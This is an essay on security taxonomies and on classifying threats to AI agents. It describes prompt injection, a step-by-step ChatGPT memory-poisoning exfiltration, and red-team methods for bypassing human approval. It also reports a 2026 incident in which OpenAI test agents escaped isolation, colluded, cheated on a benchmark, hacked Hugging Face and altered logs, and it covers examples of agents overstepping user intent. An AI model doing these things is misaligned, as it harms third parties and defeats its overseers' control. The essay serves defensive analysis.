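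Designers can use STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, before a system is built. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Designers draw a diagram of where data goes and consider each of these six threats at each point. For the agent that answers Priya's email, spoofing could be someone posing as Priya, and repudiation could be the owner denying having sent a reply when the log cannot show whether the owner or the agent wrote it. One attack may involve several of the six, but this does little harm because the designers are looking for threats they have missed and don't need to count them.

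MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 and published it in 2015. It classifies what attackers do, based largely on public reports of real intrusions. A "tactic" is an attacker's immediate aim, such as obtaining passwords, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it, such as guessing them. Security teams use ATT&CK to see which techniques they could detect. Unlike Howard's scheme, it does not require knowing the attacker's ultimate motive. Because it depends on its sources, it will be missing any technique that nobody has noticed or reported.

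| Scheme | What it sorts | Built from | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISOS, 1976 | Operating-system flaws | Three systems, with 17 flaws described in some detail | Later taxonomies absorbed its classes |
| Protection Analysis, 1978 | Operating-system errors | More than 100 errors in six systems | The collection is lost, but the classes influenced later work |
| Landwehr and colleagues, 1994 | Program flaws by origin, time and location | 50 published cases | Out of date by 2005, but a source for CWE |
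| Howard, 1997 | Incidents, from attacker to objective | 4,299 incidents reported to CERT | Led to a common language, now mainly of academic interest |
| CVE, 1999 | Individual flaws | Reports from manufacturers and researchers | In use |
| STRIDE, 1999 | Threats to a design | The security properties a system should have | In use |
| CWE, 2006 | Types of weakness | Earlier taxonomies and known flaws | In use |
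| ATT&CK, 2015 | Attacker behaviour | Mostly reports of intrusions | In use |

### One flaw with four correct answers

Howard judged taxonomies by six tests from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso. The classes should not overlap, should cover every case and should be unambiguous. Different people should put the same case in the same class. The scheme should also be intuitive enough for people to accept, and they should learn something useful from it.

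A classification can easily cover every case by including a class called "other", but this makes it somewhat less useful. When Landwehr and colleagues sorted the 50 flaws in the 1994 taxonomy by origin, nine ended up in such classes. It is harder to get different people to classify cases the same way, and Howard could not test whether they would because one person had classified everything, and only once.

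Howard also tried to place the Morris worm in the 1994 taxonomy and found that it belonged in several classes. Howard acknowledged that this test was slightly unfair, because the worm combined several flaws and each could have its own class. But Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, found the same problem with single flaws. They wanted a taxonomy to give each flaw exactly one place, as biological taxonomy does for species. They showed that each of two flaws could go in more than one class under RISOS, under Protection Analysis and under a later scheme for Unix.

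The buffer overflow in the finger program, which the worm exploited, is a good illustration. The excess part of an overlong request overwrote the program's record of what to do next, so the program went on to run instructions hidden in the request. Here is how that flaw fits the classes of the 1994 taxonomy:

| Level of description | What went wrong | Class | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's input | Nobody checked the length of the request | Validation error | Add the check |
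| The memory set aside | The request exceeded a fixed limit | Boundary condition violation | Use a language that enforces such limits |
| The running machine | A caller could alter the program's internal records and run data as instructions | Domain error | Have the processor refuse to run data |
| The network service | A stranger ended up giving commands | Inadequate authentication | Accept requests only from known users |

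All four descriptions are true. The definitions make the disagreement likely, since Landwehr and colleagues mentioned the maximum length of a buffer under validation and the size of a table under boundary conditions. The choice of class matters because each class implies a different repair, which different people would have to make. Whether a threat is labeled "new" or "amplified" also depends on the level of description.

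When categories overlap, a classifier can add a rule that assigns each case to only one. Howard's categories of attack tools overlapped because a toolkit contains programs and someone has to type a command to start it, so he classified each attack by the most sophisticated tool involved. This made the categories exclusive, but the resulting classification didn't show how often attackers typed commands.

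Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed breaking each vulnerability into "primitive conditions" instead of assigning it to a single class. For the finger flaw, the conditions might be that the program doesn't check the length of its input, that the excess can reach the program's internal records, and that the machine will run data. Removing any one of these stops the worm's attack, so a list of conditions is much more useful to a defender than a class, though less tidy.

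CWE addresses the problem with entries at several levels. The finger program's flaw, a stack-based buffer overflow, comes under the broader entry for writing outside the intended memory, which comes under a still broader one. An entry can also have more than one parent. Two analysts may still choose different entries for the same flaw, so totals by type need some caution, but a reader can at least see how the two entries are related.

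### Two agent flaws in the older classes

The flaw in Claude Code that let planted instructions send out secret keys with `ping` fits well into the current schemes. It has a CVE number, and CWE has an entry for allowlists that permit too much. In STRIDE the threat is information disclosure, and in ATT&CK the behaviour is exfiltration (the removal of data). The labels and the fix, which is to require approval for `ping`, would be the same if an ordinary malicious script had run the command.

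Prompt injection fits the 1994 taxonomy much less well. It is hard to say how the weakness entered the system, because no programmer made a mistake and nobody planted it. The closest class is "intentional but non-malicious", which Landwehr and colleagues used for covert channels because they often arise from services that the designers wanted. People likewise want models to follow written instructions. The weakness most obviously entered during training, but the taxonomy has no such stage. Nor can the weakness be located in a faulty routine, since the model's response to a sentence depends on parameters throughout the network.

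Calling prompt injection a "validation error" implies that somebody forgot a check that would have worked. CWE's entry for prompt injection has a similar problem. Its title uses the phrase "improper neutralization", as the entry for SQL injection does, although a model has no equivalent of the prepared statements that prevent SQL injection. The entry is still useful as a shared name, provided that nobody reads it as a description of the fix.

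### Why some schemes lasted

A classification seems to stay useful when its purpose outlasts the particular machines it started with. A narrow purpose probably helps too. CVE only has to establish whether two people mean the same flaw, so it could succeed without anyone agreeing on a theory of flaws. But RISOS and Protection Analysis were also narrow, and they became dated partly because they were confined to the operating systems of the 1970s. CWE has a much broader scope and is still in use.

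A steady supply of real cases keeps a classification current. The 1994 taxonomy had 50 cases and an invitation to send more, whereas CVE gets new material whenever a manufacturer announces a fix. STRIDE is an exception, because it has lasted more than 25 years without a collection of cases. Its six threats are mostly violations of properties that people want from any system, such as confidentiality and availability, and those properties have hardly changed since the 1970s.

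Somebody also has to maintain a scheme that depends on cases. MITRE maintains CVE, CWE and ATT&CK, so together they are good evidence for the value of an institution, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Maintenance is also not always enough, since the Orange Book lost its customers despite having a dedicated centre, a clear purpose and a regular supply of products to grade.

Letting categories overlap seems to be necessary for a classification to be used at a large scale, rather than a reason it succeeds. CWE, STRIDE and ATT&CK all allow overlap. The 1994 taxonomy did too, with a main class and a secondary one for the sendmail feature, but it still went out of date.

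Howard's scheme is the most instructive failure because it had nearly everything it needed: a clear purpose, thousands of real cases, an institution that received more each week and a rule for handling overlap. But nobody needed all of its labels for their own work. CERT's staff could help a site without recording the attacker's objective, so they usually left it out. CVE numbers, by contrast, are useful to the people who supply the information, among others. A manufacturer announcing a repair needs a number so that customers can find the right repair, and customers need it to check whether the repair is in place.

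This explanation is only plausible, because it is based on hindsight about a handful of schemes, most of them famous. One later event supports it. In April 2025 the US government's contract for running CVE came within a day of expiring before the cybersecurity agency CISA extended it. Members of CVE's board promptly announced a foundation to keep the list going without depending on a single government.

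## How current taxonomies classify threats to AI agents

Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in what an agent stores to influence its later work. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, classified it as an existing threat that agents make worse. Shahriar and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to May 2026, classified it as a threat that exists only because of agents. The two groups agreed on how the attack works but compared agents with different baselines.

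### What the main schemes sort

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common flaws in websites, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ten risks are hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. These overlap a great deal, which is harmless for a developer who wants a checklist. For example, one planted email could hijack an agent's goal and make the agent misuse a tool to run the attacker's code on the owner's computer. Prompt injection has no entry of its own because it can lead to most of the ten.

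ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, and it uses the same arrangement of tactics and techniques. In ATLAS, poisoning an agent's memory is a technique for persistence, which means keeping a foothold after the first session ends. An analyst can use ATLAS to describe an attack as a series of steps and look for the step that is easiest to detect.

The 2025 version of Microsoft's taxonomy divided agent failures into those unique to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, and those already known in other AI systems but more serious in agents.

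*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 66 studies and labels each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it. Suppose a timetable page contains an instruction for an agent to forward its owner's mailbox. This threat affects the model's reasoning and the mail tool, crosses the boundary between the agent and the website, and violates confidentiality. The last label covers only the kinds of agent that researchers have tested, so other kinds may still be vulnerable.

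These labels have no order, so an analyst could record that an attack affected both memory and a tool, but not which came first. The labels are better than ATLAS for finding gaps in research, but worse for reconstructing an attack. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had released code, data or other materials and found that most of the evidence concerned single agents. Attacks on groups of agents and attacks that develop over a long time had received less attention.

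| Scheme | What it sorts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | Risks to an application | Contributors' judgement, supported by published exploits and incidents |
| ATLAS | Attackers' aims and methods | Reported attacks and researchers' demonstrations |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Ways an agent can fail | Interviews, threat modelling and early experience |
| Microsoft, 2026 | The same, with seven more categories | A year of test attacks on deployed agents |
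| Baek and colleagues, 2026 | Threats by part, boundary, property and tested design | 66 studies |

### The survey of 274 papers

Shahriar and colleagues collected 274 papers on agent security, 86 of which concern threats to agents. They sorted the attacks by origin, using rules close to the definitions of inherited, amplified and new threats used for the historical cases.

- An attack is inherited if someone has demonstrated it against a standalone model and it carries over to an agent with the same mechanism and effectiveness.
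- It is amplified if the mechanism exists in a standalone model, but the paper reports more successes, fewer refusals or a wider reach once the model is part of an agent.
- It is agent-native if it cannot happen without memory, a tool, a channel between agents or a planning loop.

When a paper tested both a standalone model and an agent, the reviewers based the label on that comparison. When a paper tested only an agent, they labeled the attack "amplified" only if the paper traced the effect to a particular component. If it did not, they left the attack unclassified unless it was agent-native.

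They classified 50.5 percent of the attacks as agent-native and 41.4 percent as inherited or amplified, and left 8.1 percent unclassified. These percentages match 50, 41 and 8 labels out of 99, rather than whole numbers out of 86 papers, probably because some papers covered more than one class of attack.

The origins varied by type of attack. Of 25 labels for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, 20 were inherited or amplified. Of 36 labels for injections, 23 were agent-native, since many of these attacks arrive through tools that a standalone model does not have. In one study of amplification, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, behaved harmfully in 12 percent of cases as a chatbot and 74 percent when it controlled a browser.

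This survey calls a threat "inherited" if the agent inherits it from its language model. A jailbreak therefore counts as inherited, although conventional programs have no trained refusals to overcome. SQL injection through an agent's database tool would be agent-native under these rules because a standalone model has no database, even though websites have faced SQL injection since the 1990s. The 50.5 percent figure therefore does not mean that half of the threats to agents are new to computer security.

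Counting papers does not show how often attacks happen, because a paper counts the same whether the attack worked once in a laboratory or affected thousands of people. Researchers also have a reason to look for new attacks, since another example of a known one is harder to publish, while a thief will reuse whatever works. In nearly 57 percent of the papers that described how an attack reached the agent, it came through the user's request or the developer's standing instructions. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this partly to how easy these routes are to test. No paper described an attack on the stage at which an agent reviews its own work.

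The choice of papers can change the agent-native share considerably, even when the threats stay the same. Baek and colleagues excluded jailbreak studies unless they involved a feature specific to agents. If Shahriar and colleagues had left out all 25 jailbreak labels, the agent-native share of the remaining 74 would have been between 61 and 68 percent.

The survey is still an improvement on earlier attempts to classify large collections. One person assigned all of John Howard's labels for the CERT incidents, and the flaw collection behind Protection Analysis is lost. For the survey, a second reviewer checked each paper, a third settled disagreements, and the team released the full table. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the line between amplified and agent-native differently, and anyone who does can change the labels in the table and recalculate.

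### One attack on ChatGPT's memory

In 2024 Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, a feature that stores notes about a user for later conversations.

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The model follows them and saves a new "memory", which is itself an instruction.
3. ChatGPT loads that memory at the start of later conversations, even if the user never visits the page again.
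4. The instruction makes the model display an image from the attacker's server and put the user's words in the image's address. The Mac app requests the image, which sends the words to the attacker.

OpenAI blocked the image route in September 2024, although a web page could still plant a memory.

| Scheme | How the attack fits |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Memory poisoning: an existing failure that agents amplify |
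| Shahriar and colleagues | Persistent-state poisoning: agent-native, because a standalone model has no memory |
| Baek and colleagues | Affects memory, crosses the boundary between the agent and a web page, and violates integrity and then confidentiality, in a single agent |

The first two classifications do not conflict, because they use "new" in different senses. Microsoft's existing failures include those already seen in AI systems that are not agents, and such systems could retrieve poisoned documents before they had tools. Shahriar and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with a model that retrieves nothing. Baek and colleagues do not label threats by novelty.

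The study of eleven attacks on commercial agents classified this attack as a failure of tamper resistance, which Anderson's panel had required of a reference monitor in 1972. That classification is also correct. In general terms, someone altered stored information that a system would later trust, much as Karger and Schell's altered compiler kept reinserting a trap door. More specifically, a sentence on a web page became a lasting instruction in a stranger's future conversations, which was impossible before models had memories.

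Matt Bishop's method of breaking a vulnerability into conditions is more useful here than choosing between the two descriptions.

| Condition | Is the weakness new? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats text on a web page as an instruction | Yes | Nothing reliable inside the model so far |
| That text can cause a change to memory | No, this is an untrusted party changing protected records | Ask the user first, or block changes after the agent has read outside text |
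| Later conversations trust the memory | No, this is trusting data without checking its source | Store the source with each memory and restrict what the agent does after reading it |
| The app will send data to any address | No, this is a failure to control where information goes | Allow only approved addresses |

Removing any one of these four conditions would stop the theft. OpenAI removed the fourth, which left the planted memories in place but stopped the stolen data from leaving. The first condition makes the attack new, but a security engineer in the 1970s would have recognized the other three as weaknesses. Asking the user for approval first is the weakest fix, because people often approve requests without reading them.

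Later attacks on memory did not require a web page. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which an attacker used an agent as an ordinary user and asked questions that led it to save misleading records. When another user later asked something related, the agent retrieved the records and relied on them. The agent stored 98.2 percent of the planted records, and the attack succeeded 76.8 percent of the time on average. Giving each user a separate memory, as time-sharing systems gave each user a separate space, would prevent this version of the attack, but the agent could no longer use what it learned from one user to help another.

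Measured success also depends on which stage of an attack researchers measure. AgentPoison, another attack on stored knowledge, got the agent to retrieve the poisoned text 81.2 percent of the time but achieved the attacker's final aim 62.6 percent of the time. Many standard tests cannot detect memory poisoning, because they clear the agent's memory between tasks. Of 25 papers in the survey that measured agents' weaknesses, only one covered persistent memory.

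### What a year of test attacks changed

The 2025 version of Microsoft's taxonomy was mostly a forecast. The red team reported that the following year's test attacks had confirmed some of its predictions and contradicted others.

Microsoft's testers exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Sometimes they sent people so many approval requests that they stopped reading them. In other cases they influenced the model's decision about whether to ask, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need approval. Some attacks began with an outside message and ended with stolen data, without anyone clicking anything after starting the agent. Microsoft now recommends that fixed rules determine when to ask for approval, and that the request describe the actual tool calls instead of repeating the agent's account of them.

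Prompt injection through outside content and memory poisoning were also very common and often occurred together. A single successful injection could plant a memory that the agent carried into later sessions. In 2025 Microsoft had listed all three of these common failures as existing problems that agents amplify. In the survey, by contrast, agent-native attacks were the largest group. This suggests that the threats researchers find most interesting may differ from those that most often work against real products.

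The evidence for that is limited. Microsoft described the frequencies in words such as "very high" and gave no counts, and professional testers tend to return to methods that have worked before. Their attacks on real systems were also tests rather than incidents. OWASP and ATLAS include some real incidents alongside demonstrations, but these are examples, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. None of the schemes has an equivalent of Howard's estimate of how often a typical Internet host was involved in an incident.

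Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy after only a year. Three of them largely reflect changes in what people were using. They cover supply chains of agent tools, abuse of MCP and plugins, and visual attacks on agents that operate a screen. In a visual attack, an attacker might place instructions on a web page in text too small for a person to read.

Another addition is goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to achieve without taking over the agent completely. The first version had not clearly distinguished this from a complete takeover. False claims of authority between agents also became a separate category.

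The last two additions are harder to separate from the existing categories. Session context contamination means introducing material early in a session that distorts later decisions. It resembles memory poisoning on a shorter timescale, and if an agent saves its session to a file and resumes the next day, the same attack could belong in either category. Capability disclosure means revealing the agent's tools or the rules for when it asks permission. Testers often got this information just by asking. Such a leak is mostly an embarrassment for a chatbot, but it can help an attacker plan an attack on an agent.

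The list of categories has been unstable so far, although the revision mainly expanded it and the common threats of 2025 were still common in 2026. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications shows a similar pattern, with prompt injection ranked first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. Categories tied to a particular product or protocol, such as MCP, seem the most likely to become outdated, as the operating-system classes in the 1994 flaw taxonomy did. The properties that Baek and colleagues record, such as confidentiality, should last longer, but they are too broad for a developer to use in deciding what to test.

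### Extend the existing frameworks or write new ones?

In January 2026, NIST requested information on what agents need that existing guidance lacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 submissions. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted just over 80 substantive ones and found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the trade group USTelecom were among those who wanted NIST to add material on agents to its current publications instead of creating a parallel set.

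TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that rigid rules could lock in current methods before anyone knew which worked best, according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechNet and two banking associations asked NIST to put its advice on agents into documents that companies already use. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, argued that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law already provide a baseline, and that new laws should address only demonstrated gaps. These groups represent companies that would have to comply with any new requirements, so it is unsurprising that they prefer existing ones, but duplicate rules would be a burden.

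Other respondents doubted that current frameworks were adequate. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, accepts that controlling access and monitoring actions are old concerns, but argues that the field lacks mature frameworks for trusting an agent's judgement. A programmer can usually trace a conventional flaw to particular lines of code, fix them and test the fix. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, so even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a weakness has gone.

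The Computing Research Association, which represents research departments and laboratories, more bluntly called current security models "inadequate for autonomous agents" and said that no way yet existed to audit an agent's actions (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026, *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information*). But it wanted NIST to base guidance for agents that write code on the existing NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It also suggested studying earlier advances in computing, such as the move from assembly code to higher-level languages, though it doubted how far the lessons would transfer.

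The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) went furthest towards a new framework, arguing that an agent can be technically secure and still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour, so behavioural safety should be a separate domain of security. At the other extreme, FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) traced the principles behind one new method of misleading agents to "reflexive control", a Cold War technique for tricking opponents into acting against their own interests. That connection is true at a very general level, but it does little to help an engineer choose a defence.

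Much of this dispute arises because the two sides mean different kinds of framework. An organization that follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework tracks its systems, protects them, watches for trouble and prepares to respond. It can do all of that even for a threat nobody had imagined when NIST wrote the framework. A catalogue of attacks, however, needs a new entry for each new mechanism. This explains how Riggs and colleagues, summarizing the responses in NIST AI 800-5, could find wide agreement both that the threats were novel and that the established principles were still relevant. They also reported that many respondents saw security worries as a barrier to adopting agents, and that respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help people share information and promote standards.

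Extending a framework can still take substantial new work. NIST's SP 800-63 guidelines cover verifying people's identities online. Wallsten and Oh Lam found broad agreement that these guidelines were the right foundation for identifying agents but were incomplete. Several companies wanted each agent to have its own credentials, with permissions that an owner could withdraw at machine speed. Some were also promoting their own designs, and whichever one NIST adopts could become the default for everyone else. A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if courts, insurers and government buyers start to expect it.

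NIST has mostly extended its earlier taxonomy of attacks on AI. In November 2026 it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which builds on that work. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents, has a new index of attacks on them, and is open for comment until 18 December. The index lets people refer to a particular attack, which is closer to the modest purpose of CVE than to a complete theory of threats.

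Guidance on incidents has needed a larger addition. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that current definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the incident-response guidelines as future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that US agencies now use for advanced AI. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, kept the stages of conventional incident response but defined a new kind of incident, in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker.

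## Harm without an outside attacker, and the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In October 2026, US agencies defined a type of incident that has no attacker. A real one had already happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. In March, Anthropic had warned NIST about a different kind of harm without an attacker, in which an agent does damage without exceeding its permissions. People tend to discuss the two together because no hostile outsider steers the agent in either case. But OpenAI's agents broke a rule, while no rule prohibited the damage in Anthropic's examples, and this difference matters a great deal for preventing the harm.

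### Harm within granted permissions

In its response to NIST's request for information, Anthropic (2026) argued that NIST's guidance on securing AI systems covers two sources of harm, an adversary who attacks the system and a person who deliberately misuses it. Neither describes an agent that nobody has compromised, that works as designed, and that takes a harmful route to the goal its user set. Anthropic gave three examples:

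- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and one person's emails. The agent deletes every message in either group, but the user meant only those in both.
- An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that may not use the HR system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters in shared storage and public information.

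In the first example, whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the user meant. Suppose 400 messages arrived last month and the mailbox holds 50 from Sam, 10 of which arrived last month. The agent deletes 440 messages when the user wanted to delete only 10. Yet many people would read the request as covering all 440, so deleting only 10 could equally be the mistake. Anthropic accepts that no definition can settle such cases in advance, and asks NIST for a shared vocabulary rather than a strict test.

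An agent can also mislead itself by saving a mistaken inference in its memory and treating it as settled from then on. The result is the same as if an attacker had planted the error.

Anthropic went through NIST's publications to show that the gap was consistent. The taxonomy of attacks on AI leaves out failures that come from design flaws, and the guide to misuse leaves out accidental harm to the public. A draft on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the wording. The incident-response guide has seven examples, all beginning with "an attacker". These findings are good evidence of what the documents cover, but they do not show that NIST had overlooked the problem, since the request Anthropic was answering asked about models that cause harm without any tampering.

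### Is a deduced salary a security incident?

Suppose a budget lists the total pay of a three-person team as $310,000, and offer letters in a shared folder show that two members earn $95,000 and $105,000. The agent subtracts and learns that the third earns $110,000. It had permission to read every file it used, and it never opened the HR system.

The US government's definition of a cybersecurity incident comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The part Anthropic quotes covers events that jeopardize confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority".

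| Test | The salary example |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The agent could read every document, but it now has a figure that the company may have wanted to keep from it |
| Integrity | Nothing changed |
| Availability | Nothing stopped working |
| Without lawful authority | The agent had permission for every step, though nobody had approved the result |

Anthropic concludes that the agent did not breach confidentiality in the technical sense, but that reading is narrow, because confidentiality protects information as well as the files that contain it. Database researchers have long studied the "inference problem", in which someone combines answers they are allowed to see to work out one they are not. A statistics office that publishes average incomes, for example, has to check for groups so small that the average reveals someone's income. By that standard, the agent has leaked the salary,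 at least if it puts the figure in a report that colleagues can read.

Whether the agent exceeded its authority is harder to judge, because it depends on why the company kept the agent out of the HR system. If the company wanted to protect the system from accidental changes, the agent did nothing wrong. If the company wanted to keep salaries private, the agent obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose.

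The second half of the 2014 definition also counts violations of an organization's security or acceptable-use policies as incidents. A company could therefore already call this an incident if its policy forbids agents to work out colleagues' pay, but not if it only forbids use of the HR system. Companies can close much of the gap by changing their own policies, without waiting for NIST, but only if somebody thinks of the problem first.

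Anthropic goes too far in saying that neither test fits any of its examples, because deleting 430 emails that the user wanted to keep is an ordinary loss of integrity and availability. Only the question of authority is difficult in that case. The calendar message resembles a covert channel, which the Orange Book required developers to search for in systems of class B2 and above. Those developers were worried about programs written to leak secrets, whereas this agent uses the channel because it helps with the task.

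### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced the models' usual refusals to see what they were capable of, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet, but the isolation failed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had searched for the test's solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

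OpenAI's technical report, published in August, and Hugging Face's own disclosure give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents in the test, but the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of a shared internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
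| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |

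Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 logged events. A later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, put the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour. That total includes preparations on other companies' systems. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

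OpenAI also gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The known damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, though some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

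The agents were only trying to do well on a test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

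Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers.

OpenAI shut down the test and, on 25 July, stopped training and running the model responsible for most of the activity. It has since added more layers of isolation and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what these agents had done, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar behavior.

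### Exceeding permissions with no human attacker

An outsider without authority got into Hugging Face's systems and read private data, which is an incident under any definition, so the gap that Anthropic described did not arise there. Hugging Face could recognize and contain the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, or that no person had sent them.

For OpenAI, the trouble came from its own agents, but they were acting outside their permissions. Their environment was meant to keep them off the internet, and some of them acknowledged a limit in their written reasoning. One agent described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that the task concerned the test's target, not Hugging Face, and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents can adopt one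 another's goals.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, but people told the agents to attack software, weakened their refusals and let the tests continue after the first alerts. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions OpenAI provides to customers cut the rate of such attacks by more than 99%, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same.

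California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that figure is right, most of the cases were presumably much less serious, because OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

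### Anderson's insiders

James Anderson, whose panel proposed the reference monitor in 1972, later studied how to detect misuse of a computer from its audit records. His company's report *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) distinguishes three cases. In external penetration, someone with no right to use the computer breaks in. In internal penetration, a user of the computer tries to get data they have no right to use. In misfeasance, a user misuses data they are allowed to use.

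The 1980 study also describes three kinds of insider, in order of how hard they are to detect. All three have counterparts among agents.

| Insider | What the audit records may show | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Masquerader, who uses someone else's login | Extra activity, perhaps at odd times or in unusual amounts | OpenAI's agents when they used other people's Hugging Face credentials |
| Legitimate user, who misuses their own access | Nothing unusual, if the misuse is small | The agent that works out salaries |
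| Clandestine user, who can take control of the machine | Nothing, if they suppress the records | OpenAI's agents once they had administrator access |

Detecting the first two depends on knowing what is normal for each user. James P. Anderson Co. doubted that any statistical method could catch someone who printed Snoopy calendars or took two extra records. The salary agent might likewise open only two extra files. The company also pointed out that nobody can detect use at an abnormal time if a user normally works at any hour of any day, as many agents do.

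To counter clandestine users, it suggested keeping separate records for each major part of a system, so that an intruder would have to suppress all of them. This worked fairly well in 2026. OpenAI's agents altered some logs they could reach, but Greenblatt found no successful changes to the records behind the transcripts during the week the investigation covered.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum a month before the attack, warns that agents working inside an organization could pose insider threats. It also counts accidental harm from misaligned actions as a security risk. Several passages match Anthropic's response almost word for word, so the paper is not independent support for Anthropic's view.

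Anderson's definitions leave a gap like the one Anthropic found at NIST. The 1980 study defines a "threat" as a possible deliberate and unauthorized attempt to do harm, and a "risk" as accidental exposure through faulty hardware or software. The salary agent fits neither definition, because it took each step to complete its task and nothing malfunctioned. But an employee who emails a confidential file home to finish some work doesn't fit either, and employers dealt with such employees long before they had agents.

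### Accidents and runaway programs

Security specialists have always worried about accidents as well as attacks. The Ware report included accidental disclosure as one of its three classes, and a 1994 bulletin from NIST's Computer Systems Laboratory (CSL) listed errors and dishonest employees alongside outside hackers. But an engineer investigating the CTSS password printout could find the design error and correct it, whereas an agent's idea of using a calendar invitation can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

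Runaway programs are a closer precedent. Hayum and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading programs. Those programs only made trades, which they had permission to do. A trader later admitted placing fake orders to manipulate prices, so the example is not entirely free of wrongdoers. It still counts against Anthropic's claim that harm of this kind "barely existed" in traditional software. But the trading programs could not look for a different way to make money once trading went badly.

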